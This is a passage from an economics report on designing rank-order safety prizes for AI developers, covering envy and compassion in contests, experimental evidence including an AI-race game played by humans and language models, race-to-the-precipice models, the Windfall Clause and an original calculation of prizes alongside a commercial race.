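The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defend welfarism with an argument from unanimity. They argue that anyone who gives weight to something other than people's utility must sometimes violate the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better for society. Chang (2000) examines this argument in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*.

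In the contest, a designer who ignores envy might insist on an effort of 1, although an effort of 0.67 would leave it $1.1 million better off and the developers no worse off. If it gave each developer $300,000 of the $1.1 million, all three would prefer the lower effort. Ignoring envy would then mean overruling everyone involved, assuming the designer represents the people whom the safety effort protects.

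The case against counting envy comes partly from within utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi wanted social welfare to reflect people's own preferences, but he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. In his view, our moral duties to others rest on goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt someone else out of ill will. A person with hostile preferences still belongs to the moral community, but those preferences don't count towards social welfare.

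Harsanyi's rule would remove envy (α) from the social calculation, but it is hard to see why it should remove compassion (β), since a winner who feels bad for the loser isn't being hostile. If a government counts compassion and ignores envy, its ideal contest induces an effort of 0.92. The rule would also exclude the pleasure of spiteful winners, so their extra effort would be a waste.

Chang uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen to argue for excluding objectionable preferences. In one society, the government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If the resulting levels of utility are the same, a welfarist has to judge the two societies equally good. The philosopher R. M. Hare objected that such examples are too fanciful to test a moral theory, because in reality cruel desires are never strong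 enough to outweigh the suffering they cause. Chang answers that the desires needn't be especially strong if enough people share them.

Envy in a safety contest is much milder than torture, and it may not be malicious. Since only luck separates the two developers, the loser may feel the result is unfair without wishing the winner any harm. Weinzierl mentions that John Rawls distinguished envy from legitimate resentment of inequality, but Fehr and Schmidt's α doesn't capture this distinction.

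To avoid the conflict with unanimity, Chang proposes that a theory of fairness give the Pareto principle priority and apply its other rules only when people's interests conflict. The designer should then accept a smaller spread in the voluntary contest, where all three parties can gain from it. But if entry is compulsory and the prizes only refund the cost of effort, a smaller spread would relieve the developers and expose the public to more harm. A rule against counting envy could settle that conflict in the public's favour.

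Weinzierl offers a more practical reason for such a rule. Policymakers can't trace all the consequences of a policy, and a traditional principle may contain knowledge that their models lack. If a society treats envy as a legitimate claim, people might slowly come to trust each other less, even if nobody can predict how. In Weinzierl's survey of Americans, about half rejected redistribution based on envy, even when it would directly increase total welfare, and the share rose when the questions made the role of envy more obvious. This fits his explanation, but respondents may simply think that envy deserves no reward. Kaplow, whom Weinzierl quotes, sees no convincing reason of principle to ignore preferences such as envy, but accepts that doing so may be good policy.

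If the designer of a safety prize pays more to developers that say they hate losing, every developer has a reason to say so.

In taxation, the choice may matter less than the philosophical dispute suggests. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Paternalism against Veblen*, compare a government that respects people's concern for relative consumption with one that disregards it, and find that the best rules for marginal tax rates are often very similar. In the contest, the answer depends on how the designer regards its own spending. A foundation with a fixed budget has to compensate developers for envy, whatever it thinks of envy morally, because they won't enter otherwise. A government that disregards envy and sees the compensation as a transfer within society would pay it and ask for first-best effort.

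## Do AI developers dislike unequal payoffs?

Grund and Sliwka had employees in mind, such as colleagues competing for a promotion. In a safety contest the contestants would be companies, but the people who run them may also mind if a rival takes home more money. The shortfall in effort depends on whether they mind enough to give up some of their company's money to narrow the gap.

### Three reasons to want to win

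A developer might work hard to avoid coming second for any of three reasons. It may just want the larger prize, which is ordinary self-interest. It may want the status of being first, whatever the prize is worth. Or it may dislike being paid less than its rival, more so the larger the difference. Only the last is envy in Fehr and Schmidt's sense.

All three make a developer try harder for a given pair of prizes, but they affect the designer's costs differently. In the two-developer example, selfish developers exert first-best effort when the prize spread is $20 million and the prizes add up to $10 million. If each developer also values first place itself at $5 million, a spread of $15 million is enough, and the prizes need only add up to $5 million, because each developer has an even chance of winning the status as well as the money. If coming last feels as bad as coming first feels good,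 the designer pays the same total as it would with selfish developers. A designer who took a desire for rank to be a dislike of inequality would therefore shrink a contest that was working well.

In principle, the three motives can be distinguished by what a developer would pay for. An envious developer would pay to shrink a rival's lead even if it had no hope of catching up, while one that cared about rank would pay only if doing so changed the ranking. A self-interested developer would pay in neither case, unless the rival's extra money threatened its own business later. Most of the evidence comes from situations in which at least two of these motives would lead to the same behavior.

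### How strong is the dislike in people?

Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Social Utility and Decision Making in Interpersonal Contexts*, asked people how satisfied they would be with various settlements of a dispute. The answers depended on what the other person got as well as on what they got themselves. Fehr and Schmidt cite this study to support their assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. But the ratings also changed with the relationship between the two sides, and with whether the dispute was personal or about business, so numbers from one setting may not apply to another. The settlements were also imaginary, so people had no money at stake when they rated them.

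For choices about real money, Fehr and Schmidt turned to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who refuses a low offer gives up money to avoid being behind, so refusals are informative about α. The offers themselves are informative about β, though a proposer may also be generous for fear of a refusal. Fehr and Schmidt chose a few round values that roughly matched the results:

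| Envy (α) | Share of people | Compassion (β) | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | | |

Fehr and Schmidt's averages are 0.85 for envy (α) and about 0.32 for compassion. Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled average is almost the same for compassion but little more than half as high for envy. The few people with an α of 4 account for nearly half of Fehr and Schmidt's envy average.

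These numbers describe bargaining, and people may not have the same preferences in a contest. Eisenkopf and Teyssier (2013), in *Principal-Agent and Peer Relationships in Tournaments*, note that inequity aversion is not always consistent across games, and designed a contest to reveal it directly. They put 102 students into groups of one employer and two workers, who stayed together for 20 rounds. Each worker chose an effort e between 0 and 20, at a cost of e²/20. In the winner-takes-all version, the better performer received a prize of 16 points. In the other version, the two workers split the 16 points according to the chance each would have had of winning the prize with the same efforts. A selfish, risk-neutral worker would choose an effort of 10 in both versions.

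The employer also chose between a generous guaranteed payment and a lower one. Average efforts were:

| Guaranteed payment | Winner takes all | Shared prize |
|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 13 points | 8.4 | 6.6 |

Sharing the prize reduced effort by about a fifth. The reduction is significant at the 5% level with the lower guaranteed payment but only at the 10% level with the higher one, and it isn't significant in the simplest regression. There was no reduction at the start, but one emerged and grew over the rounds.

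Eisenkopf and Teyssier's explanation is that envious workers who share a prize can make their payoffs equal by both putting in little effort, which isn't possible when the winner takes all. But partners who meet 20 times may also learn to hold back simply because it saves them both effort, and this cooperation may be harder to keep up when one of them wins the whole prize each round.

The students' level of effort is weaker evidence of envy than the difference in effort between the two versions. With these prizes and errors, Grund and Sliwka's formula predicts a winner-takes-all effort of 10 × (1 + α − β), which is more than 10 if envy (α) is stronger than compassion (β). The students averaged at most 9.6. Either their envy and compassion roughly cancelled out, or something else, such as risk aversion or a partial truce, lowered their effort.

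About half of the workers ignored the employer's generosity, and only these workers responded to how the prize was divided. They chose an effort of about 9.3 in the winner-takes-all version and 5.7 in the shared one. The test statistic that Eisenkopf and Teyssier report for this gap is too large to have come from 33 separate people. They seem to have counted every round as an independent observation, which overstates the evidence. They conclude that people compare themselves with either their competitor or their employer, but not both. If developers behaved like this, some of them might care less about a rival's prize than about how well the designer was treating them.

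Eisenkopf and Teyssier (2013, *Envy and loss aversion in tournaments*) also found in an experiment that limiting the inequality between contestants lowered their effort.

Field evidence points the other way. Frey, Schaffner and colleagues (2008), in *Looking Awkward When Winning and Foolish When Losing*, followed professional basketball and football players over time and concluded that inequity aversion helps explain how relative income affects their performance. *Do Employees Care about their Relative Position?* (2008), which also uses data from the two sports, reports that envy reduces individual performance.

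The two results are compatible if envy affects people differently depending on whether effort can remove its cause. A contestant who tries harder is less likely to end up behind, but a footballer whose team-mate has a bigger contract can't change that by running faster, and may just resent it. In a safety contest, the prizes have not yet been awarded when developers choose their effort, so the laboratory result is the closer match. A developer that resented some earlier, settled inequality might behave more like the footballer.

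People also respond to rank itself. Gill, Kissová and colleagues (2015), in *First-place loving and last-place loathing*, told people their rank on a task and compared those who had made the same effort but received different ranks by chance. Those who came first or last increased their effort most. Envy can explain why people in last place try harder, but not why people in first place do.

### The AI-race experiment

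In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported a contest that looks much more like AI development. They recruited 471 people online and paired them to play companies racing for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covered 338 of them, because some failed a comprehension test and more ran out of time.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choice also earned points straight away:

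| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The risk of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who always chose it. Losers kept their points whatever they had chosen.

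Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both were wrong. They expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' willingness to take risks, which they measured with a choice between gambles before the race, to predict how often players chose Unsafe, but it didn't. After seeing how people played, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, where players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

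The evidence that players fear falling behind is rather weak. The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had failed. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect is just significant in the regression that adjusts for players' first moves (p = 0.048), but not without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

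The rival's last move was a much better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so. This could be retaliation or an attempt to keep pace. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the association isn't a causal estimate, because each player's choices depend on everything that has happened in the race so far.

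Envy and self-interest could both explain why players take more risks when they are behind. An envious player dislikes being behind and can remove that by catching up. A player who cares only about money also has more reason to take risks when behind. In a ten-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe choice gains a player 1.4 points in the round but adds nine percentage points to a winner's chance of losing everything. A player who is sure to win loses more than 9 points on average from that added risk. A player who is sure to lose risks nothing, because only winners can suffer a setback, and a player who is slightly behind also has a chance of overtaking and winning 100 points. With a maximum risk of 10%, a sure winner loses only a little over 1 point on average from the added risk, less than the 1.4 points gained, which fits the greater use of Unsafe in that group.

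Researchers could separate envy from self-interest by having people run the same race against a computer that replays an earlier human player's moves but receives no money. The players' monetary incentives would stay the same, but they would have nobody to envy. If players who were behind were less reckless than they are against a human, that would be evidence of envy. Fernández Domingos and Han couldn't make this comparison because every version they ran had a human rival and the same prize for winning.

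### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race, with copies of the same model competing against each other. They compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
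| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

A model's choices in a game are not decisions by the company that trained it, and OpenAI's two models had very different results. The findings therefore can't be used to rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by how much they dislike losing. Each model's play also varied less than that of the human players, who as a group used a wide range of strategies.

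The effect of being behind depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which resembles the human finding. When Pham and colleagues told it to act as a risk-taking executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). They suspect that this reversal is partly because a player that chooses Unsafe more often is more likely to be leading. Without such instructions, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested with different personas, switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

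A player can't envy a rival's lead without knowing who is ahead. Pham and colleagues separately tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but reconstructed the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The researchers didn't report the same test for the seven models in the table, which may well do better, but a model's choices don't by themselves show that it understood the game.

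The study would be stronger evidence about developers if companies let such models decide how much to spend on safety. Even then, the wording of the instructions might affect the models' decisions more than any preference they had.

### Do groups and managers behave like individuals?

Companies make large decisions in groups, and in experiments groups tend to be more selfish than individuals. In *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) had groups of three play the ultimatum game against other groups. The groups offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less. Both differences suggest weaker inequity aversion. A group that accepts a low offer takes the money even though it ends up with less than the other group.

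In *Revealed distributional preferences* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2014), individuals and teams chose between ways of dividing money. Teams were more generous than individuals when they were behind the other side, and behaved similarly to individuals when they were ahead. A substantial share of the individuals counted as inequality averse, but none of the teams did. Fewer teams than individuals were spiteful, and far more favoured the division with the larger total.

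If the board of an AI company behaved like these teams, its envy would be close to zero. But the people in these teams had just met and had no history with the other side. The leaders of AI companies know each other, and some used to be colleagues. A founder with a grudge and a controlling stake may behave more like an individual than a team.

There is evidence that executives notice what their peers do and earn. *Executive Networks and Firm Policies* (Shue, 2013) studies Harvard Business School MBA graduates, who had been assigned to sections at random. Executives from the same section later resembled each other more than those from different sections of the same class, particularly in their pay and in how their firms approached acquisitions. The similarity was more than twice as strong in the year after a class reunion. Because the sections were random, contact between peers must have played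 a part. But the similarity in pay could also arise without any dislike of unequal pay, because friends exchange advice and information, and an executive who learns that a friend earns more can use that to argue for a raise.

Coles, Li and Wang (2018), in *Industry Tournament Incentives*, studied the gap between a chief executive's pay and that of the best-paid chief executives in the same industry. Firms with a larger gap tended to perform better and take more risk. They attribute this to self-interest, since an executive who does well may be hired for one of the better-paid jobs. Envy would produce the same pattern in a contest, but the effect was stronger where executives could move more easily between firms. This supports the self-interest explanation, because an envious executive would mind the gap whether or not they could easily move.

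None of these executives had to choose between more money for their company and a smaller gap with a rival. Even if they dislike earning less than their peers, they may not mind their company winning a smaller safety prize than a rival, unless their own pay or reputation depends on it.

A company's motives are hard to infer from its actions, as a decision by Anthropic shows. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

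Self-interest explains this easily, because a company without a lead risks losing customers and staff if it stops. So does a concern for rank, since a company with a comfortable lead can pause without losing its place. Envy could also explain why it would refuse to fall behind. Compassion explains it poorly, because a compassionate leader would slow down to let its rivals catch up, while a company that pauses only with a significant lead expects to keep it. Anthropic may also have believed that pausing would leave less careful companies in front, which would give even a company that cared about neither money nor rank a reason to keep going.

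### What should a designer assume?

A designer has no direct estimate of a company's α or β, and would find one hard to get. It could offer a developer a choice between two payments: $1 million for itself and the same for its rival, or $1.05 million for itself and $1.5 million for its rival. A developer that turned down the extra $50,000 would appear to have an α of at least 0.11. But a developer with no envy might also refuse out of self-interest, because a rival competing for the same customers could spend its extra money on chips and engineers.

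The designer can still ask how much the answer matters. With the original errors and first-best effort at 10 units, the second-best formula simplifies to

second-best effort = 10 × (1 − 2β) / (1 + α − β).

| Assumption about developers | α | β | Effort of each | Designer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 10 | $10 million |
| Average person's envy, no compassion | 0.467 | 0 | 6.8 | $4.6 million |
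| Average person (Nunnari and Pozzi) | 0.467 | 0.331 | 3.0 | $0.9 million |
| Average person (Fehr and Schmidt) | 0.85 | 0.315 | 2.4 | $0.6 million |

Setting compassion (β) to zero in Nunnari and Pozzi's averages more than doubles the effort the designer would choose. If β reaches 0.5, the designer is best off holding no contest, however small α is. Fehr and Schmidt estimate that 40% of people are at least that compassionate.

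But compassion is harder to believe of a company than the rest of the assumption. A compassionate developer that won a safety prize would be worse off because its competitor hadn't, and directors who acted on this would have to explain it to their shareholders. The most reasonable assumption is therefore that β is zero. It could be negative for a company that enjoys beating its rivals, and a negative β would bring the designer's choice closer to first-best effort.

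Envy is harder to rule out because the industry has personal rivalries. But the team experiments suggest that envy is weaker in companies than in individuals, so the average person's α of 0.467 is better treated as a high value than as a best guess. The designer could plan for an α of zero and check that the contest would still be worth holding if α were nearly 0.5. On these assumptions, it would choose an effort between 6.8 and 10 units.

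## What changes when developers are already racing for a commercial prize?

A range of 6.8 to 10 units rests on the assumption that the developers compete only in the safety contest. But AI companies already compete for customers, staff and investors, and whoever gets ahead earns more. Safety effort can make a developer fall behind in that race, so a safety prize has to compensate for falling behind as well as for the effort. On the other hand, the race makes the developers' incomes unequal whether or not anyone offers a safety prize. Under some assumptions, this removes the inequity cost that kept a safety contest from eliciting full effort.

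### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple model in which several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster leaves every team with nothing.

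A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth its enmity times the level of safety, since either team's AI has to work before anyone benefits. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

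safety = µ / (enmity × number of teams),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity brings both teams to full safety. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 80%.

For two teams, 1/µ is the probability density of the difference between their capabilities, evaluated at a tie, so it plays the same role as g(0) in the safety contest. A large value helps the designer of a safety prize but is dangerous in the race, because cutting safety then has more effect on who wins.

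Knowing more makes the teams less careful. With two teams, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, there is no risk when neither team knows any capabilities. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when both teams know both. When both are known, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a team that is 0.2 ahead, with an enmity of 0.5, chooses a safety of 0.4. If it were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake.

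Enmity is broader than envy. Even a selfish developer has an enmity of 1 if it earns nothing when a rival wins, because losing the race and a disaster both leave it with zero. Envy raises enmity further. With an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.1, a developer that would earn nothing if its rival won has an enmity of 1.33, so it would prefer a disaster that ruined them both to losing. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values above 1 from their model. They suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

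### Giving away part of the winnings

Enmity also falls if winning is worth less. Under a Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the race. They assume that winners and losers value the donations equally, and define *donation enmity* as how far the donations fall short of the value of winning. At a donation enmity of 0.4, a company values a donated dollar at 60 cents. The clause changes enmity to

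enmity × (1 − pledged share) / (1 − pledged share × donation enmity).

The leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 has a safety of 0.4. If both companies pledge half of any windfall and donation enmity is 0.4, their enmity falls to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises to 0.64. The leader gives up half its windfall if it wins, but its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51 because its AI is more likely to work. A pledge of 71% brings the leader to full safety and raises its payoff to 0.71. The leader gains from giving away most of its windfall because without the pledge it would probably have caused a disaster and earned nothing.

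Companies gain most from signing the clause when the race is most dangerous. A leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway only loses by signing. Each company would also like the others to sign while it stays out, so Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only once every company has signed. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world may be able to obstruct any court that tries to collect.

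### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a commercial prize speeds up a race in one detailed scenario. Three developers pass through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize, but going faster leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at one developer destroys the stakes of all three.

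In this scenario, the racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months. Under a common rule set to maximize the three developers' joint payoff, it would take 69 months.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer another month of delay must make the world before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, the month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for getting the money later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again make up for the later payment, 0.5 arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

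The scenario can also run with either of the two forces switched off:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. If the developers already count all of the hazard they cause, removing the contest eliminates only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest eliminates 65% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the ignored hazard multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it causes needs only a third as much reward to go faster.

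These are scenario calculations, not estimates of what real companies do. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the 50% research share. The strength of the contest is then whatever makes racing developers choose 50%, so in the model the contest would always account for whatever part of the hurry the other forces don't. When the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, averaging 44%. If full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest leads to a 50% share, however strong it is.

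The common rule, at 0.06% of the computing power, is also close to a halt. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the risk is still 47%. Commercial rivalry can account for much of the danger in this scenario, but the exact percentages depend on the inputs.

### Safer developers may go faster

The scenario's most worrying result for the designer of a safety prize is that developers race faster when they all do more safety research. When each developer raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, its capability research rises from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for serving customers. As a result, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%.

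Developers speed up because safety knowledge makes each step less dangerous, so they give up less by hurrying. Gan's figures for more productive safety research imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if developers had not sped up, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. With the same 25% safety share, the common rule would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

A similar loss would make a safety prize worth less. If faster development offset a quarter of the harm prevented, ten units of safety effort would prevent a net $7.5 million of harm instead of $10 million. First-best effort in the standard example would then be 7.5 units.

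Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary and doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can't slow the race, though audits that lead to more safety research could lower the risk by a limited amount. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

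### Will rivals slow down too?

If one developer in Gan's scenario slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what binding all three developers to the rule would achieve.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms developing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they say that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. Near the point where all developers move at the same speed,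 a little restraint by one slows the others if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, and speeds them up if it is small.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, adding firms makes the race riskier because firms shift resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Extra money can make development safer when there are few firms, but it makes development more dangerous past that critical number. A safety prize is also extra money, and the winner can spend it on the race.

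In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. When the danger above it is low, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. When the danger is high, pacing (keeping to the threshold) is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. In this middle range, the firms would rather pace together, but a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will race too. A designer might achieve more here by giving each firm reason to trust the other than by paying either.

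In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Firms can grow without any risk as fast as the threshold rises, so a faster rise makes keeping pace with it more profitable. In Gan's scenario, faster progress on safety encourages racing, because it reduces the danger at every speed and developers therefore have less to lose by hurrying.

Hidden capabilities also have different effects in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they make pacing harder because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses its safety once and can't respond to what the others do, so openness can't deter cheating and only lets the leader see how close its rival is.

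### Adding a safety prize to the race

None of these papers adds a rank-order safety prize to the race. The following calculation adds one and is this report's own. It uses the two developers from the standard example, so α is again 0.3, β is 0.1, g(0) is 1/2, and money is in tens of millions of dollars.

The developers now compete for two prizes. The winner of the race earns M more than the loser, and the winner of the safety contest receives D more. Winning one does not change a developer's chance of winning the other. Luck affects both contests equally, so g(0) is the same for both. Each unit of safety effort lowers a developer's performance in the race by k units. Each developer's work on capability stays constant.

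Half the time, one developer wins both prizes and ends up M + D ahead. The other half, each wins one, and the gap is the difference between M and D. The expected gap is therefore

½ × (M + D) + ½ × |M − D| = the larger of M and D.

As long as D is smaller than M, the safety prize is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it, and by the same amount. On average, it adds no inequality and so no inequity cost.

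A developer choosing its safety effort, s, must consider what the safety prize is worth if it wins the race and if it loses. If it wins the race, also winning the safety prize puts it M + D ahead instead of M − D, which is worth (1 − 2β) × D after accounting for compassion. If it loses the race, winning the safety prize leaves it M − D behind instead of M + D, which is worth (1 + 2α) × D. The two cases are equally likely, so the safety prize is worth (1 + α − β) × D on average, the same as in a contest with only one prize. By the same reasoning, winning the race is worth (1 + α − β) × M.

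One more unit of safety effort raises the chance of winning the safety prize by g(0) and lowers the chance of winning the race by k × g(0). The developer stops when

(1 + α − β) × (D × g(0) − k × M × g(0)) = C′(s).

Rearranged, this gives the spread that the designer needs:

D = C′(s) / [(1 + α − β) × g(0)] + k × M.

The first term is the spread that would induce the same effort without a race, which is 1.67 for first-best effort. The second compensates a careful developer for falling behind in the race. If M is 4 and k is 0.1, the second term is 0.4, and a D of 2.07 induces an effort of 1. The first $4 million of the safety prize only offsets the incentive to race, so a smaller prize would induce no effort.

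The developers already bear an expected inequity cost of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the safety prize doesn't change it. If the designer holds the safety contest only when both enter, a developer that stays out still races as before and faces the same expected inequality, so the designer has to pay only for effort. A winner's prize of 1.53 and a loser's prize of −0.53 are enough. The designer keeps 1, as it would with selfish developers, and has no reason to settle for less than first-best effort.

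The table shows the designer's best choice for different commercial prizes when k is 0.1.

| Commercial prize (M) | Safety spread (D) | Effort of each | Inequity cost added by the safety prize | Designer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Grund and Sliwka's shortfall in effort disappears once the commercial prize reaches about $18.5 million, but only if the designer can charge the loser. If it can't, it must pay the winner $20.7 million and the loser nothing to get first-best effort, which prevents harm worth $20 million. Without the race, the same designer would have paid $16.7 million.

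### When safety costs too much ground

The value of k matters a great deal, and the published models assume different values. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety takes a full unit off the score, so k is 1. In Gan's model, extra safety research at first displaces service to customers and doesn't slow capability research, so k is close to zero. Askell and colleagues note that being first may bring little advantage, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market and its rules. If so, M would be small.

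When M is 4, the scheme stops working once k exceeds about 0.25. The designer could still calculate the D that satisfies the condition, but it would be so large that a developer could gain by doing less safety work than its rival and relying on a better chance in the race. The contest then has no equilibrium in which both developers make first-best effort. When k is 0.1, the scheme stops working once the commercial prize exceeds about $140 million.

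The stakes in AI are far larger than that. If the race were worth $10 billion and k were 0.1, a safety prize would have to exceed $1 billion to draw any effort. A noisier safety measure would help keep the contest stable but require an even wider spread. A Windfall Clause would reduce the commercial prize the designer has to compete with. If the developers in the example pledged half of the $40 million to causes they valued equally no matter who won, the required spread would fall from 2.07 to 1.87 and the expected inequity cost from 1.6 to 0.8.

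### What developers compare

The most important assumption is that developers compare their total income. If they compared each prize separately, the safety prize would cause its own envy and compassion, however unequal the race had already made their incomes. A D of 2.07 would add 0.83 to the inequity cost. The designer would go back to eliciting an effort of 0.67 and keep only 0.28, because it would also have to offset the race.

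It isn't obvious which comparison a company would make. Its accountants add all income together, but executives may feel differently about losing a public award for safety than about losing sales. If they are neither envious nor compassionate, inequity doesn't lower their payoff under either comparison, and first-best effort needs a spread of 2.4.

Independence matters nearly as much. Holding effort fixed, with a D of 2.07, the expected inequity cost changes as follows:

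| Who wins the safety prize? | Expected gap | Expected inequity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always the loser of the race | 1.93 | 0.77 |
| Independent of the race | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| Always the winner of the race | 6.07 | 2.43 |

The bottom row may be closer to the truth than the top one, because a developer with more money and better engineers has an advantage in both contests. The top three companies in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also among the commercial leaders. A designer could reduce inequality by always giving the safety prize to the loser of the race, but that would pay developers for falling behind rather than for being safe.

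The calculation also assumes, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula does, that the disutility from inequity rises in proportion to the payoff gap. If doubling the gap quadrupled the disutility, the safety prize would raise the expected disutility even when D was below M, because the cases in which one developer won everything would count for more.

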